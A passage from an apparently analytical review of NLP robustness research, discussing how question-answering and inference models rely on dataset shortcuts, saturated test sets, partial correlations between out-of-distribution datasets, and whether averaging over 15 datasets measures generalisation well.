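TriviaQA is therefore the best of these datasets for exposing shortcuts but among the worst for training. Štefánik and colleagues looked at dataset size, passage length and format, but found that none of them explained the training results well. Part of the cause may be that SQuAD's questions are unfamiliar to a model trained on TriviaQA, as weaker models tend to show larger gaps. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole cause, because SQuAD's questions are just as new to models trained on NewsQA or Natural Questions,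 and those models relied on shortcuts about as little as the SQuAD model did.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) also found similarities between SQuAD and Natural Questions. Of the three shortcuts tested, the position of the answer in the passage made learning easiest on both datasets, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD. The paper measured ease of learning by estimating how many bits of information a model needs to learn the answers when a particular shortcut works.

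If datasets share shortcuts, a model's OOD score can rise while the model becomes more dependent on them. Mikula and colleagues found cases of this when they tested methods meant to remove shortcuts from a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD. One method, confidence regularisation, makes a model less sure of its answers on examples it could solve with a shortcut. When they used it against the question-word distance shortcut, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but the model's reliance on the shortcut also grew by 1.1 points.

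A model can also rely less on a shortcut but score lower on OOD datasets. LearnedMixin trains the main model alongside a second model that uses the shortcut, so that the main model learns what the shortcut can't explain. It reduced reliance on the shortcut the most on average, but lowered F1 by an average of 5.3 points across three OOD datasets. Some of that loss may come from giving up shortcuts that still worked on those datasets. Some may be a general loss of accuracy, since the method often lowered accuracy on SQuAD too.

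Prompted models can also rely on the shortcuts found in SQuAD, even if they weren't trained on it. Mikula and colleagues tested two models without fine-tuning them further: T0, which was trained on many tasks but not SQuAD, and Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks, including SQuAD. T0 relied on shortcuts even more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD did, while Flan-T5's average reliance was almost as low as people's.

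Newer models still benefit from shortcuts in old test sets, at least in natural language inference. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy the models kept. With three possible answers, guessing scores 33 per cent, so a model that falls from 89 to 72 per cent keeps (72 − 33) / (89 − 33), or about 70 per cent. Models that answered directly kept 36 to 72 per cent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool models. The one model that reasoned before answering kept similar shares on both.

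To rule out memorised answers, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from text published after the start of September 2026. When nouns were removed, all eight large language models kept more accuracy on items in MNLI's style than on items without MNLI's best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested models on BioASQ, one of the 15 OOD datasets in Awadalla and colleagues' testbed. Models did well on damaged text there too, in this case because they could answer many of the questions from medical knowledge. A high BioASQ score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model reads an unfamiliar passage.

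### Saturated test sets

Some test sets have become too easy to be informative. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reviewed 177 research papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets.

On 14 of the pairings, all of them classification tasks, at least one model scored over 90 per cent on the dataset it was trained on and lost no more than 3 points on the new one. RoBERTa-Large, for example, scored 92.4 per cent on the film reviews it was trained to classify and 94.9 per cent on Amazon product reviews. Pairings like these leave almost no room for a method to improve robustness.

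No reading-comprehension model both exceeded 90 F1 and kept its score on new data. For each out-of-distribution dataset, the table below shows the SQuAD-trained model whose score dropped the least.

| New dataset | Model | SQuAD F1 | New F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | OPT-13B | 91.3 | 83.6 | 7.8 |
| HotpotQA | OPT-6.7B | 91.8 | 73.6 | 18.2 |
| NewsQA | OPT-13B | 91.3 | 66.5 | 24.8 |
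| Natural Questions | OPT-6.7B | 91.8 | 65.6 | 26.2 |
| SearchQA | OPT-2.7B | 91.6 | 59.9 | 31.6 |
| RACE | T5-11B | 93.8 | 57.1 | 36.8 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that all the reading-comprehension pairings remain suitable for robustness research. That was reasonable in 2023, but the models date from 2022 or earlier and are small by current standards, so some of these gaps may have closed since.

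The 3-point limit is also too strict for some datasets. People would fail it on NewsQA, where they score 10 points lower than on SQuAD. Even when trained on NewsQA, OPT-6.7B reached only 60.3 F1 there, which suggests that much of the 24.8-point drop has little to do with training on SQuAD. But Gupta and colleagues' NewsQA results need some caution, because they include a T5-Large trained on NewsQA that scored 22 F1 on NewsQA and 88 on SQuAD, which looks more like a fault in training or scoring than a real difference in ability.

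### Gains on one dataset and gains on another

A model that does unusually well on one OOD dataset may not do so on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this for natural language inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models of 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets at many points during training.

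Scores on two OOD datasets usually rise together as a model learns the task, which reveals little about whether the datasets measure the same kind of robustness. Partial correlation removes this common rise. For each OOD dataset d, Boglioni and colleagues fit a curve f that predicts the OOD score from the ID score. At each checkpoint t, they subtract the prediction from the observed score:

$$e_t^{d} = \text{OOD}_t^{d} - f^{d}(\text{ID}_t)$$

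The partial correlation between two datasets is the ordinary correlation between their values of e. These values closely resemble effective robustness, except that the curve is fitted to checkpoints from a few training runs instead of to many finished models.

In this invented example, a model has four checkpoints and two OOD tests, A and B.

| Checkpoint | ID score | A: observed | A: predicted | A: difference | B: observed | B: predicted | B: difference |
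|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 56 | 55 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 4 | 90 | 82 | 80 | +2 | 64 | 65 | −1 |

The model's scores on out-of-distribution test sets A and B both rise at every checkpoint, and their ordinary correlation is 0.94. But whenever the model scores higher than predicted on A, it scores lower than predicted on B, and the partial correlation is −1.

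Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the real data. The same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not strengthen in larger models. A model's accuracy could also differ widely between test sets. OPT-30B trained on SNLI scored 86.0 per cent on MNLI but 49.7 per cent on PAWS, a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

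With 128 training examples, every OPT model scored within about 4 points of 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing, on both PAWS and ANLI. This weakens the result, because variation at that level is mostly noise, and correlations with noise would change sign from model to model anyway.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to question answering, where higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy more reliably than in language inference. Nobody seems to have reported partial correlations for the 15 question-answering datasets, although the testbed's scores would be enough to calculate them across models.

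### Averaging over 15 datasets

Awadalla and colleagues base their main results on an average over 15 datasets, including SearchQA and Natural Questions. Štefánik and colleagues object that averaging many datasets does not necessarily measure robustness better than using one well-chosen dataset. In their experiment, the average had a correlation of 0.76 with the shortcut ranking, slightly below TriviaQA's 0.81.

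I don't think this is a strong argument against averaging. The difference between 0.76 and 0.81 comes from a single pair of models, and a researcher can't know that TriviaQA is the better choice without first measuring reliance on shortcuts. Choosing one of the five OOD datasets at random would give an expected correlation of only 0.53. Štefánik and colleagues' average includes the SQuAD score, but without it the correlation is still about 0.72. Averaging therefore protects fairly well against choosing a bad test set, even when two of the five are poor.

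Gupta and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B illustrate the risk of using only one. With eight solved examples in its prompt, the model scored 84.0 F1 on SQuAD, 66.9 on Natural Questions and 56.2 on NewsQA. It lost about 17 points on Natural Questions, less than any of the fine-tuned models, but 28 on NewsQA, more than OPT-13B lost. A study with only the first dataset would favour prompting, and a study with only the second would favour fine-tuning. (The comparison is rough, because some of Mistral's scores are identical for different source datasets, so its solved examples may not all have come from SQuAD.)

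An average can still hide differences between datasets, and Boglioni and colleagues' results are a reason to expect them. A model with an average effective robustness of +5 could be 5 points above the trend on every dataset, or 20 points above on half of them and 10 below on the other half. A developer whose documents resemble news articles should give more weight to the NewsQA result than to the average.

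Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of shortcuts that the datasets share. If choosing an answer near the question's words works on all 15, it raises the average score just as it raises the score on each dataset. Such shortcuts may account for part of the OOD scores of models fine-tuned on SQuAD, in which case prompting could have a larger advantage in use than the testbed shows. The advantage could also be smaller, if the prompted models resemble T0. Štefánik and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because all ten of their models were fine-tuned on SQuAD.

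Researchers still use the same datasets as evidence of generalisation. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) trained AI search agents on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and used five other datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as its strict OOD test. These agents find their own passages, so the correlations Štefánik and colleagues found may not apply to them, but the datasets could still share shortcuts.

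Tests that change individual examples can reveal shortcuts that testing on whole datasets does not, if the changes are valid. Gupta and colleagues re-examined TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms to make a model fail. It appeared to cause errors on 94.9 per cent of the MNLI examples that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly. The figure fell to 6 per cent once they excluded edits that had changed the correct answer and edits that a simple detector could spot.

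They recommend contrast sets instead, in which people write groups of nearly identical examples with different answers. A model gets credit only if it answers every example in a group correctly, which is difficult if it relies on a shortcut. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters did much worse by this measure than on the original questions, including those from DROP. Contrast sets are also fairly quick to make, since an expert can write about 1,000 examples in a week.
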